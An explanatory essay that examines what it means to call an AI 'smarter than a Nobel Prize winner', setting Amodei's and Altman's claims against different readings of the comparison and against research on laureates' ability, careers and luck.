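# Nobel laureates as a standard for AI scientific ability

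## What does it mean to call an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner?

The Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine are the best-known awards in science, and many people take their winners to mark the top of human scientific ability. Since at least 2024, heads of AI companies have used those winners as a yardstick for the systems their companies build. The comparison sounds exact, because the prize is a definite thing and the list of winners is public. But it is rarely clear what the winner and the AI are supposed to be competing at. ("Laureate" here means a winner in one of these three sciences. The literature, peace and economics prizes come in only by name.)

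Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most detailed version of this comparison in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He defined "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence", with a list of properties. The first is that the AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". He repeated the whole definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and wrote that such a system could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

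Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made a shorter claim about the present. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), he said at the opening of a petroleum industry conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that AI was "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist" at the start of the year and that "now it's mostly smarter than them". He did not mention the Nobel Prize in the reported remarks, but "our smartest scientist" describes much the same people.

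Both men sell the systems they are describing, which is a good reason to ask what would count as evidence but not to assume they are wrong.

### Amodei's definition, item by item

Amodei's list has six items, and only the first mentions a Nobel Prize:

1. In "pure intelligence" the AI beats a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
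2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, from text and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can order materials or direct experiments through them.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, with questions where necessary, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
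5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

His summary of all six is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

An AI could satisfy some of the six items without the others. It could reason as well as any laureate and still be slow, expensive to run and confined to a chat window. A million copies of a merely competent researcher, each working at fifty times human speed, would do an enormous amount of science, even if no single copy were anywhere near as able as a laureate. So if a data centre full of AI systems produces a great discovery, that is evidence about the six items together, but much weaker evidence about the first item, being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

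Retellings tend to lose this. Fast Company (2024) described the subject of the essay as superintelligence, "AI that exceeds human intelligence". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) explained the "country of geniuses" as machines with Nobel-winning genius across numerous sectors, such as chemistry and engineering. Amodei's own wording also grew stronger. To convey the risks, he asked readers in 2026 to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". This compares them with *any* winner, where the definition had *a* winner, and changes "smarter" to "more capable", which could cover some of the other five items.

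In a footnote, Amodei defines intelligence as "a general problem-solving capability that can be applied across diverse domains", including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He adds that researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one thing or a collection of separate abilities, but he sets that debate aside.

Anyone who wants to measure whether an AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate first has to decide whether intelligence is a single quantity or a bundle of abilities. If it is a single quantity, people and machines can be ranked on one scale, as they can be by height. If it is a bundle, an AI can be far ahead of a laureate in recall and algebra but far behind in choosing which questions are worth working on. Whether that AI is smarter then depends on how much weight each ability is given. Today's AI systems are uneven enough that the choice of weights probably decides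 the result in many cases.

He writes that an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. These are also odd examples for a Nobel comparison, because physicists, chemists and medical researchers do not win the prize for any of them.

### What limits discovery besides intelligence

Amodei thinks discoveries depend on more than intelligence. He borrows from economics the idea that the value of one more unit of something depends on what else is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He suggests that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and ask what else limits a project once intelligence is plentiful.

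Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" names five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments must be run in sequence. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. Small errors compound exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a huge gain in computing power extends predictions only a little further. The fourth is human constraints, such as clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical law, which sets, for example, a minimum energy for erasing one bit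 of information. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, though physical laws stay fixed.

If he is right, discoveries are a noisy measure of intelligence and can understate or overstate it. An AI could reason better than every laureate and still produce no cure for years, because clinical trials take years. A laureate's discovery came partly from the data and equipment that happened to be available, so the prize is imperfect evidence of the laureate's intelligence.

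Amodei argues that in biology, the field he knows best, skill matters most. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him "skill and not random search". He adds that many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. The successful projects were often small and unpromising at the start, which suggests that money was not the main cause.

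Repeat discoverers are some evidence that skill matters, but a scientist who has made one famous discovery gets a bigger laboratory and better students, which would help produce a second discovery even if skill played no part. The CRISPR delay seems like better evidence. The idea was the only obvious thing missing during those years, although a historian of the field might well object that other tools had to mature first.

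### What Altman's sentence could mean

Altman's claim includes no list, and its meaning depends almost entirely on the word "mostly". It could mean that AI is smarter than the best scientists at most tasks, or in most fields. A listener could also take it to mean that AI is smarter than most scientists, which is a far weaker claim, since few scientists come close to winning a Nobel Prize.

Anadolu Agency published two versions of Altman's claim on the same day, and they need quite different evidence. Its English report, which The Express Tribune carried, describes AI as "mostly smarter than the brightest scientists". Its Turkish report, *OpenAI CEO'su Altman yapay zekanın şu an çoğu bilim insanından zeki olduğunu*, gives his claim as AI now being smarter than most, with the word for "scientists" added in brackets. The English wording is the better guide to what he said.

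Altman's earlier remarks do not narrow down the meaning much, because he has cited different kinds of evidence at different times. Business Today (2025) quoted him as saying that AI systems could "outperform the smartest humans at some of our most challenging intellectual competitions", which are contests with set questions. In a Stanford talk that The Decoder reported, he argued that language models had already passed human intelligence in some areas, and he cited a discovery, an OpenAI model's disproof of a long-standing mathematical conjecture.

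Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, treated the Abu Dhabi statement as marketing and recalled that OpenAI was widely mocked in 2025 for advertising GPT-5 as having "PhD-level" intelligence. But he conceded that the PhD-level claim had "sort of" come true in 2026, and he mentioned OpenAI's announcement of a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

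### What the prize rewards

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish inventor and industrialist, created the prizes in a will he signed in 1895. Under the will, as quoted in the statutes of the Nobel Foundation, the physics prize is for "the most important discovery or invention within the field of physics", the chemistry prize for a discovery or improvement, and the prize in physiology or medicine for a discovery. He also created prizes for literature and peace. The first prizes were awarded in 1901. A prize in economic sciences was added in 1969 to mark the 300th anniversary of Sweden's central bank, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Nobel Prize*.

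A science prize therefore rewards a piece of work. The Nobel Foundation statutes require that experience or expert scrutiny has shown the work to be of outstanding importance. Committees don't test the winner's reasoning or ask what else the winner could do. The official citations also focus on the work. Nobel Prize Outreach records, for example, that Louis Brus shared the 2023 chemistry prize "for the discovery and synthesis of quantum dots", which are tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. A scientist who makes one great discovery and then nothing more of note gets the same medal as someone who makes five. Extraordinary general ability doesn't earn a prize unless it leads to an important discovery.

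A few other rules matter for the comparison with AI. No more than three people may share a prize, candidates cannot nominate themselves, and the committees do not consider work by someone who has already died. Nobel Prize Outreach's counts for the years up to 2023 add up to 346 prizes in the three sciences. Of these, 150 had a single winner, 92 had two and 104 had three. Because most of these prizes were shared, "a Nobel Prize winner" is a slightly awkward unit for measuring one mind.

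The pattern continued in 2026, when six people shared the three science prizes (Laboratory News, *Nobel Prizes 2026 science winners named*, 2026). The medicine prize went to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel (Science and Technology Daily, *2026 Nobel Prizes Honor Pioneering Scientific Achievements*, 2026). All three are known for their part in optogenetics, a technique that makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them. Two years earlier, Amodei had listed optogenetics among the rare discoveries that drive biology, so his idea of a great discovery does seem to overlap with the Nobel committees'.

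There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics or computing. In mathematics the usual stand-in is the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union gives every four years to two to four mathematicians no older than about 40. In computing it is the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives every year. The gap matters because mathematics and programming are two of the five fields that Amodei names, and AI has advanced especially fast in both. If an AI proves a great theorem, as a Fields medallist might, whether that makes it "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" depends on whether a Fields Medal counts as equivalent to a Nobel.

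Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as two of the creators of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The prize honoured them for building the tool, and it is no evidence that AlphaFold has a laureate's ability at anything except predicting protein shapes.

### Four readings of the comparison

People who say that an AI is smarter than a laureate could mean at least four things.

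On the *exam reading*, the claim means that the AI scores higher than laureates on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Testing this would mean giving the AI and a group of laureates the same unpublished questions under the same conditions and comparing their scores. The AI's scores are the easiest kind of evidence to collect, but the comparison also needs scores from laureates, who would be harder to recruit for a three-hour exam. This reading is also the furthest from what the science prizes reward, because they are awarded for new work rather than for answering questions with known answers.

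The *own-field reading* is a much stronger claim. It means that the AI does better research than the laureate in the laureate's own specialty, so it would have to beat a protein chemist at protein chemistry. To test this, the laureate and the AI would each choose an open problem in the field, plan the work, carry it out and write it up. Other specialists would then rate the results without knowing which was which. Both sides should choose their own problems because this may be one of the things a great researcher does best, and a test that gave them a well-posed problem would not measure it.

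On the *breadth reading*, the AI beats the laureate in fields outside the laureate's own. The protein chemist would face questions in particle physics, software engineering and epidemiology. The evidence would come from comparing the AI with one person who attempts all the same tasks across many fields.

Finally, on the *output reading*, the claim means that the AI produces discoveries as important as those that win prizes. The comparison is with prize-winning work, so no laureate needs to take a test. Specialists would have to confirm that the finding is correct and new, judge its importance against past prize-winning discoveries, and work out how much of it came from the AI and how much from the people running it. Checking correctness can be quick, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but establishing importance can take decades. The Nobel Foundation statutes allow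 prizes for older work whose significance has only recently become apparent.

An AI might satisfy one reading but fail another. Millions of fast copies of a mediocre AI researcher might stumble on a great discovery, which would satisfy the output reading but not the own-field one. An AI might also out-think every laureate in the laureate's own field but discover nothing because it lacks data, for the reasons Amodei gives.

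### Why breadth is the easiest to satisfy

Nobel laureates are specialists. Outside their specialty, they are clever and well trained but lack the relevant knowledge, so an AI that has learned from textbooks and papers in every field does not have to be brilliant to outperform them there.

An AI can be "smarter across most fields" than a Nobel laureate and still be worse in the laureate's own field. Suppose there are *n* fields, and a laureate performs at a high level *H* in one and a lower level *L* in the others. The AI performs at the same level *M* in every field, above *L* and below *H*. It then outperforms the laureate in *n* − 1 of the *n* fields, which is 80 per cent of them if there are five fields and 98 per cent if there are fifty.

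Averaging scores across fields gives the laureate little credit for their expertise when there are many fields. A laureate who scores *H* in their own field and *L* in the others averages *L* + (*H* − *L*)/*n* across *n* fields, so the AI does better on average if its score *M* is higher than that. If *H* is 9 and *L* is 3, the AI needs to score above 4.2 when there are five fields and above 3.12 when there are fifty. As the number of fields grows, this threshold falls towards *L*, the level of an intelligent outsider, so the ability that won the prize hardly affects the result, and an equally bright scientist with no prize would set nearly the same threshold.

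Amodei's phrase "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" could mean that the AI beats a single winner in most fields, including fields outside that winner's expertise. It could also mean that in most fields the AI beats that field's own winner. The rest of his essay fits the second, more demanding reading better. He describes a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world" and predicts that powerful AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. A system that merely knew more chemistry than a physicist does would be unlikely to achieve that, except perhaps with a very large number of copies working at once.

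Breadth is still valuable. Amodei expects faster progress partly because he thinks scientists could make hundreds more discoveries if they were better at connecting existing biological knowledge. No human can read all of that knowledge, and an AI with broad but moderate knowledge might find some of the connections. But the discoveries would then be the evidence of the AI's ability, which is the output reading again.

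### Which laureate, with how much time and what tools?

"A Nobel Prize winner" could be many different people, of very different ages. Lawrence Bragg won the 1915 physics prize at 25, according to Business Standard's *Facts about Nobel prizes* (2014). The average age of winners across all the prizes is 59, and slightly lower in the sciences, according to DW's *Nobel Prize records*. People also stay laureates for life. Chen Ning Yang won the physics prize in 1957 and died in October 2025 at 103, according to Nobel Prize Outreach. The natural standard would be laureates at the age when they made their discoveries, but a test could only use living laureates as they are now. If many of them were long past their best work, the test would make the AI look better than it should.

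The standard also depends on which laureate the AI is compared with. An AI is smarter than *a* laureate if it beats one person, possibly the weakest on the list. Beating a typical laureate is harder. To be smarter than *any* laureate, as in the 2026 thought experiment, an AI has to beat the best of several hundred people, which could happen long after it beats a typical one.

The comparison also depends on how much time each side gets. Amodei puts the AI's speed at 10 to 100 times that of a human, so in one week it could do between ten weeks and nearly two years of human-equivalent work. Giving both sides a calendar week would therefore partly test speed. Since Amodei lists speed separately, giving both the same amount of human-equivalent working time seems a better match for the first item on his list, "pure intelligence". The number of copies should be matched too, with one copy compared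 to one laureate, and a thousand copies that pool their attempts compared to a large research group.

Longer contests also tend to help the human outside their own field. A chemist given two years to work on a physics problem, rather than an afternoon, can learn a good deal of physics.

The result of the comparison can depend on which tools the AI and the laureate are allowed. Laureates normally work with libraries and computers, and in most experimental fields they also rely on a laboratory of students and technicians. Amodei imagines the AI directing experiments as a senior scientist directs graduate students. If the AI has people to run its experiments, the laureate should also have them. It is harder to decide whether the laureate may use an AI. Working scientists now do, but allowing it would make the comparison a test of what the human adds.

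### An invented example

All the people and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI takes exams and attempts research tasks in five fields: chemistry, physics, physiology, mathematics and programming. It competes against a Nobel laureate in each of the three sciences, a Fields medallist in mathematics and a Turing Award winner in programming. The chemistry laureate also attempts the research tasks in all five fields. Exam marks are out of 100. For the research tasks, everyone gets one month of working time and an ordinary computer, and judges rate the results out of 10 without knowing who produced them. A separate panel counts the AI's discoveries of prize-winning importance.

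| Field | Exam: AI | Exam: field's prizewinner | Research: AI | Research: field's prizewinner | Research: the chemist | AI's prize-level discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 92 | 85 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Physics | 94 | 88 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Physiology | 90 | 84 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 96 | 90 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Programming | 95 | 82 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Whether this AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields depends on the reading. On the exam reading, it is smarter in all five fields. On the breadth reading, it also meets the standard, because it beats the chemist in every field except chemistry. On the own-field reading, it falls short, because it wins in mathematics and programming but loses in all three sciences that have a Nobel Prize. On the output reading, it has reached the standard only in mathematics, and someone who counts only Nobel subjects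 would say it has not reached the standard at all.

A much weaker AI, with a research rating of 4 in every field, would lose to the prizewinner in each of the five fields, usually by a wide margin. Judged by breadth, it would still count as smarter than the chemist, because it would beat the chemist in four of the five fields and have a higher average rating (4 compared with 3.8).

The other verdicts are easier to change. If a 90-year-old whose month of research earns a 5 replaces the original physics laureate, the original AI wins in physics too. It then wins in three fields out of five, and the own-field answer changes from no to yes although the AI is the same. The result can also change if the original laureates have two years instead of one month. The chemist might use the time to learn physics and physiology and reach a 7 in both, while the AI gains nothing from the extra time. The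 chemist would then beat the AI in three fields out of five, and even the breadth reading would give the answer no.

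## How do laureates differ from other scientists in ability?

In the invented example, the chemistry laureate's research earned a 9 in chemistry and a 2 or 3 in every other field. Nobody seems to have tested real laureates this way. Researchers have relied on indirect evidence, mainly intelligence tests of eminent scientists and gifted children, and the publication records of laureates. Laureates and people like them do much better than the average scientist on these measures, but it is harder to tell how much of that lead is due to ability.

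### Test scores

The American psychologist Anne Roe published the best-known study of eminent scientists' test scores in the early 1950s. She picked 64 researchers whom specialists in their fields considered outstanding. Many of them would get nearly everything right on an ordinary IQ test, so Roe put together harder tests of verbal, spatial and mathematical reasoning. She also gave these tests to doctoral students who had taken standard IQ tests. That let her convert the scores to the IQ scale, where the average is 100 and about 2 per cent of people score above 130.

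| Roe's test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical (physicists left out) | 128 | 154 | 194 |

Roe left the physicists out of the mathematical test because it was too easy for them. The extreme scores are unreliable. A score of 194 would mean an ability found in fewer than one person in a billion, and a test calibrated on a group of graduate students can't be that precise. The medians are more believable. According to *Roe's scientists* (2013), a blog post about the study, the 64 participants did much better than scientists or PhD holders generally do.

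At least eight of the 64 won a Nobel Prize before or after Roe tested them, including Julian Schwinger, Linus Pauling and Luis Alvarez. Roe reported the scores by field, so the laureates' results are unknown. Her sample can show that eminent scientists tend to score very high, but not that the scores made them eminent, since anyone who does badly on tests has trouble getting into a doctoral programme. Two of the experimental physicists scored only in the 120s on the verbal test, which is ordinary for a university graduate.

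Starting in 1921, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman selected Californian children with IQs between 135 and 200 and followed them through their lives, as *A Journey into Chaos* recounts. None of the 1,528 people in his eventual sample won a Nobel Prize in science, but two children he had tested and rejected later did. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 physics prize. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* cites Alvarez, who was about ten when he scored too low for Terman's study, as evidence that IQ matters less than people think.

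Terman's failure to select a future laureate is weaker evidence about laureates' ability than it looks. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold...*, simulated his selection from 168,000 candidates, allowing for the imperfect reliability of his tests. They found that he was unlikely to catch a future laureate, mostly because laureates are so rare and his cutoff was so high. Terman kept about 0.9 per cent of the candidates. By a rough calculation, even if those children were thirty times as likely as the rest to win a Nobel Prize, they would account for only about a fifth of future laureates. With two future laureates among the candidates, Terman would then have missed both about 60 per cent of the time.

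Alvarez is an odd case for either side of the argument, because he failed to qualify for Terman's group as a boy but was included in Roe's less than thirty years later. Either he was one of Roe's lower scorers, or a single test at age ten underestimated his ability.

### Does more ability keep helping at the top?

Many people believe that intelligence stops mattering above some level, often put at an IQ of about 120. If that were true, it would matter little whether a person or machine was smarter than a laureate.

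The best evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. The children took the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds, at age 13, so that even the very gifted rarely reached the top of the scale. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes the later achievements of more than 2,300 of them, all in the top 1 per cent for their age. More than 25 years after the test, the top quarter of this group were still significantly more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or obtained a patent. The study found similar differences after controlling for level of education and university quality.

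The study also tracked 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 per cent earned doctorates, 15 per cent held patents and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. In the general population, fewer than 2 per cent earn a doctorate and about 1 per cent obtain a patent.

*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed the wider literature and found little consistent evidence for a threshold. Several of the studies that did find one were small, and their thresholds differed. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* surveys earlier studies, which found almost as many different thresholds as there were studies.

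More measured ability probably keeps helping, but it predicts achievement only loosely. Wai and Brown cite an analysis of many studies in which the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science was 0.19, which means that ability accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in achievement. The true correlation may be higher, because most of those studies relied on self-reported achievements and left out gifted samples.

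The tests also leave out some relevant abilities. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 gifted adolescents who took the SAT and tests of spatial ability. Of these, 160 had published research or obtained a patent by age 48. The SAT scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variation in the kind of creative work these people had done, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18 per cent.

These studies measure achievements such as patents and tenure, which thousands of people have for every Nobel laureate. It would be surprising if the trend stopped before the Nobel Prize, but laureates are too rare for any of them to check.

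### What laureates' careers look like

Publication records are more direct evidence because they cover laureates themselves and the kind of work that wins prizes. For the classic account, *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American laureates and traced their careers. She found that they published heavily from the start and took particular care to get proper credit for their most important papers.

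*Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) tested such observations quantitatively, using the publication histories of 545 of the 590 people who won a science Nobel between 1900 and 2016. For comparison, it matched each of the 177 laureates who first published after 1960 with 20 randomly chosen scientists in the same discipline who had started in the same year. These 3,540 scientists all had careers of at least ten years and well-kept Google Scholar profiles, so they were probably somewhat better than average, and the study may understate the laureates' lead.

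In the first five years of their careers, the future laureates published 11.15 papers on average, against 6.59 for the comparison group. The gap in impact was much larger, with the future laureates' papers 6.33 times as likely to rank in the top 1 per cent for their field and year by citations over ten years. A large gap remained when Li and colleagues excluded the laureates who had already published their prize-winning work in those five years.

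Since these papers came long before the prize, the prize can't explain the gap. A famous supervisor might explain some of it. Almost all the extra papers had co-authors, and a student who joins an excellent laboratory gets good problems and good colleagues along with the training. But laureates' early solo papers were about twice as likely as their early joint papers to later win the prize, which is hard to attribute to colleagues.

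Laureates tend to say that their real skill is choosing problems. Hagen (2021), in *The problem of scientific greatness and the role of ordinary scientists*, quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who concluded from interviews that "almost to a man" they stressed finding important problems as well as solving them. Hagen argues instead that laureates have been "notoriously bad" at this because a constant search for deep problems often leads nowhere. Successful people's explanations of their own success are also weak evidence, and an unsuccessful scientist might well claim the same skill.

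### The random impact rule

Scientists do not build up to their best work as they gain skill, according to *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016). Among 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first they published, the last or any in between. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues called this the random impact rule. Most scientists do publish their best paper in their first 20 years, but only because they publish so many of their papers then.

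Prize-winning work can come very early or very late in a career. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 physics prize for the first paper he published. John Fenn won the 2002 chemistry prize for work he did late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Laureates' most-cited papers fall at random points in their sequence of publications, as other scientists' do, once the prize-winning papers are removed. Li and colleagues found this by looking at each laureate's three most-cited remaining papers. The prize-winning papers themselves tend to come early, which Li and colleagues suspected was a side effect of how the prize works. Laureates waited 17.6 years on average between the discovery and the prize, so scientists who make their great discovery late may die before they can receive it.

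### The Q model

Even if the timing of a scientist's best work is random, its quality seems to depend partly on the scientist. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every physicist's papers draw their citations from the same distribution, so that physicists differ only in how many papers they publish. The model fitted the data badly. For example, among three physicists with about 100 papers each, one repeatedly produced highly cited work and another hardly ever did.

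They therefore proposed a model in which a paper's impact, measured as its citations after ten years, is the product of two numbers:

*impact* = *Q* × *p*

Each scientist has a *Q* that stays the same for a whole career. *p* is luck, drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. The distribution is log-normal, meaning the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve, so most draws are modest and a few are enormous. To estimate *Q*, Sinatra and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the citations across all of a scientist's papers, subtracted a constant and converted the result back from a logarithm. A single huge success barely moves that average, so a high *Q* requires many good papers. The three physicists had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

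*Q* was also generally stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of 823 long careers, and in 95.1 per cent of them the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by *Q* identified the Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, number of papers or citations to their most-cited paper.

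An example shows how much luck matters in the model. Suppose that Alice has twice Bob's *Q* and that each publishes 50 papers. This is a big advantage for Alice, since a physicist with double the typical *Q* would be in roughly the top 7 per cent of the group that Sinatra and colleagues studied. Doubling *Q* adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the logarithm of each paper's impact. If the logarithm of *p* has a standard deviation of 1, a random paper of Bob's will still have more impact than a random paper of Alice's about 31 per cent of the time.

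A Nobel Prize depends on the best paper, however, and Alice's advantage there is larger. The luckiest of 50 draws averages about 2.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.46 between careers. The difference between two careers therefore has a standard deviation of 0.46 × √2, or about 0.66. Alice's best paper leads by 0.69 on average, so Bob's is better only if his luck exceeds hers by more than 0.69, which is a little over one standard deviation. In a full calculation, Bob's best paper beats Alice's about 14 per cent of the time. With the value that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physicists, 0.96 instead of 1, the figure is about 13 per cent.

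If nine more scientists exactly like Bob joined them, Alice would still be by far the most able of the eleven, but one of the other ten would write the best paper more than half the time. If real science works similarly, laureates as a group have an unusually high *Q*, but many scientists without a prize have a higher *Q* than some laureates.

Luck's share depends on which scientists you study. In the physicists' data, *p* accounts for about 82 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of impact and *Q* for the rest. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 1.2 million scientists and found much lower shares for luck, such as 52 per cent in theoretical computer science and 56 per cent in astronomy. One likely reason is that the physicists had all spent at least 20 years in research. People who stay that long are more alike than scientists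 in general, so luck explains more of the differences between them.

A fixed *Q* is also a simplification, because scientists have hot streaks, periods when their papers do much better than usual. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) notes that the Q model describes differences between people, not changes within a career. Typical scientists have one streak, most often lasting about 3.7 years. Li and colleagues found that laureates averaged 1.93 streaks, most often lasting about 5.2 years, and that 88 per cent of prize-winning papers came during a streak.

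### Is *Q* really ability?

The main objection to reading *Q* as ability is that it includes the effect of anything that multiplies a scientist's citations by a constant factor. If a professor at a famous university gets twice as many citations as an equally able colleague elsewhere because more people read the professor's papers, the professor's *Q* will be twice as high. Money, good students and a large field could have the same effect. Sinatra and colleagues concede that the mathematics stays the same if *Q* reflects other factors, and that they don't know how far it depends on education, institution or gender.

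*Q* also includes any skill at choosing problems, so the model can't separate choosing good problems from solving them well. If a scientist always picked projects with twice the usual potential, the model would record a doubled *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues describe *p* as the potential of a project and found no link between *p* and *Q*, but this doesn't show that great scientists are no better than others at picking projects.

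Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, goes further and argues that the pattern could arise without any differences in talent. In his model, researchers copy many of their citations from other people's reference lists, and they are more likely to copy citations to scientists who are already highly cited. From misprints that spread from paper to paper, he had earlier estimated that about 80 per cent of citations are copies. He simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. By pure chance, the probability that one scientist would have three is only 0.2 per cent.

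This proves that a high *Q* need not mean talent, but it doesn't show that real careers work this way. Simkin's simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so the simulation can't test whether *Q* would stay level over a career. If reputation mainly determined *Q*, it should rise as scientists become better known, but for most scientists it doesn't. Sinatra and colleagues also found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a scientist's *Q*.

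The prize raises a scientist's fame overnight, which allows another check on whether fame affects citations. Li and colleagues found that the average impact of laureates' new papers fell by 11.1 per cent in the year after the prize and recovered within four years. They take this as a sign that other scientists respond to the quality of the work and not to the author's status. This is decent evidence, but most laureates were already famous, so the prize may have added little to their standing with the people who cite them.

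Citations seem to match Nobel prizes well, although Simkin argues that they match prizes poorly. In his figures, 90 of 97 recent laureates were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and 45 were in the top 6,000, out of the millions of people who publish research. The match is much weaker in mathematics. Only 22 of 60 Fields medallists were on the list, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not, so *Q* is probably a poor guide to mathematical ability.

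*Q* probably reflects ability in part. Laureates' early successes and the steadiness of *Q* both fit that view, but a good start in a good laboratory could also partly explain both, and no one has yet determined how much each contributes.

### Laureates outside their own fields

These career records all cover work in or near a laureate's specialty. The claim that an AI is smarter than a laureate "across most relevant fields" also depends on how good laureates are in other fields.

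Marie Curie is the only person to win Nobel Prizes in two different sciences, physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, and both were for work on radioactivity. Some laureates have done badly when they moved further from the work that won them the prize. Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 chemistry prize for his work on chemical bonds, spent much of his later life arguing that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds and help cancer patients live longer. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for cancer patients, but he kept defending the idea. Kary Mullis, who shared the 1993 chemistry prize for inventing a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS long after the evidence was overwhelming.

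But there are also examples to the contrary. In 1980 Alvarez, the particle physicist who was turned away by Terman as a boy, proposed with his geologist son and two chemists that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Most geologists now accept that an impact was at least a major cause.

These anecdotes are a biased sample. A bad theory about AIDS makes news because a laureate holds it, but nobody counts the laureates who gave sensible opinions about other fields or kept quiet.

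The closest thing to systematic evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that after the prize, laureates were much more likely than chance would predict to take up a topic they had never published on (14.2 per cent against 1.8 per cent). Jean-Marie Lehn, for instance, won the 1987 chemistry prize for work on molecules that trap other molecules or ions, and then moved to studying how molecules assemble themselves, a new topic but still within chemistry. The dip in impact was short and came at about the same time as these moves, which suggests that laureates can learn a new topic quickly, though Li and colleagues warn that the dip and the moves may be unrelated.

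A laureate's general ability is probably high in every field. Roe's theoretical physicists had a higher median score on the verbal test than her anthropologists did. But Pauling and Mullis had plenty of general ability and were still wrong about medicine. They seem to have lacked a specialist's knowledge of the evidence and sense of which results to trust. So on the breadth reading, the AI is usually being compared with a very bright amateur, who is sometimes overconfident.

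## How much do luck, timing, resources and prize rules decide who wins?

Richard Roberts, who shared the 1993 medicine prize for work on gene splicing, puts luck first, while other laureates tend to stress finding the right problems. "My big tip is to be lucky," he says in Times Higher Education's *Missed out on a Nobel prize?*, because so much depends on being in the right place at the right time.

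The Q model uses a single number for luck, which covers everything about a paper except its author. In real careers, bad luck can mean that another team publishes first, a rival has the only suitable telescope, or a scientist dies while the committee is still waiting for confirmation.

### Discoveries that several people make

Two or more people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that these discoveries didn't need one particular mind. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported a closer study of 264 such "multiples". Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and 34 involved more than three.

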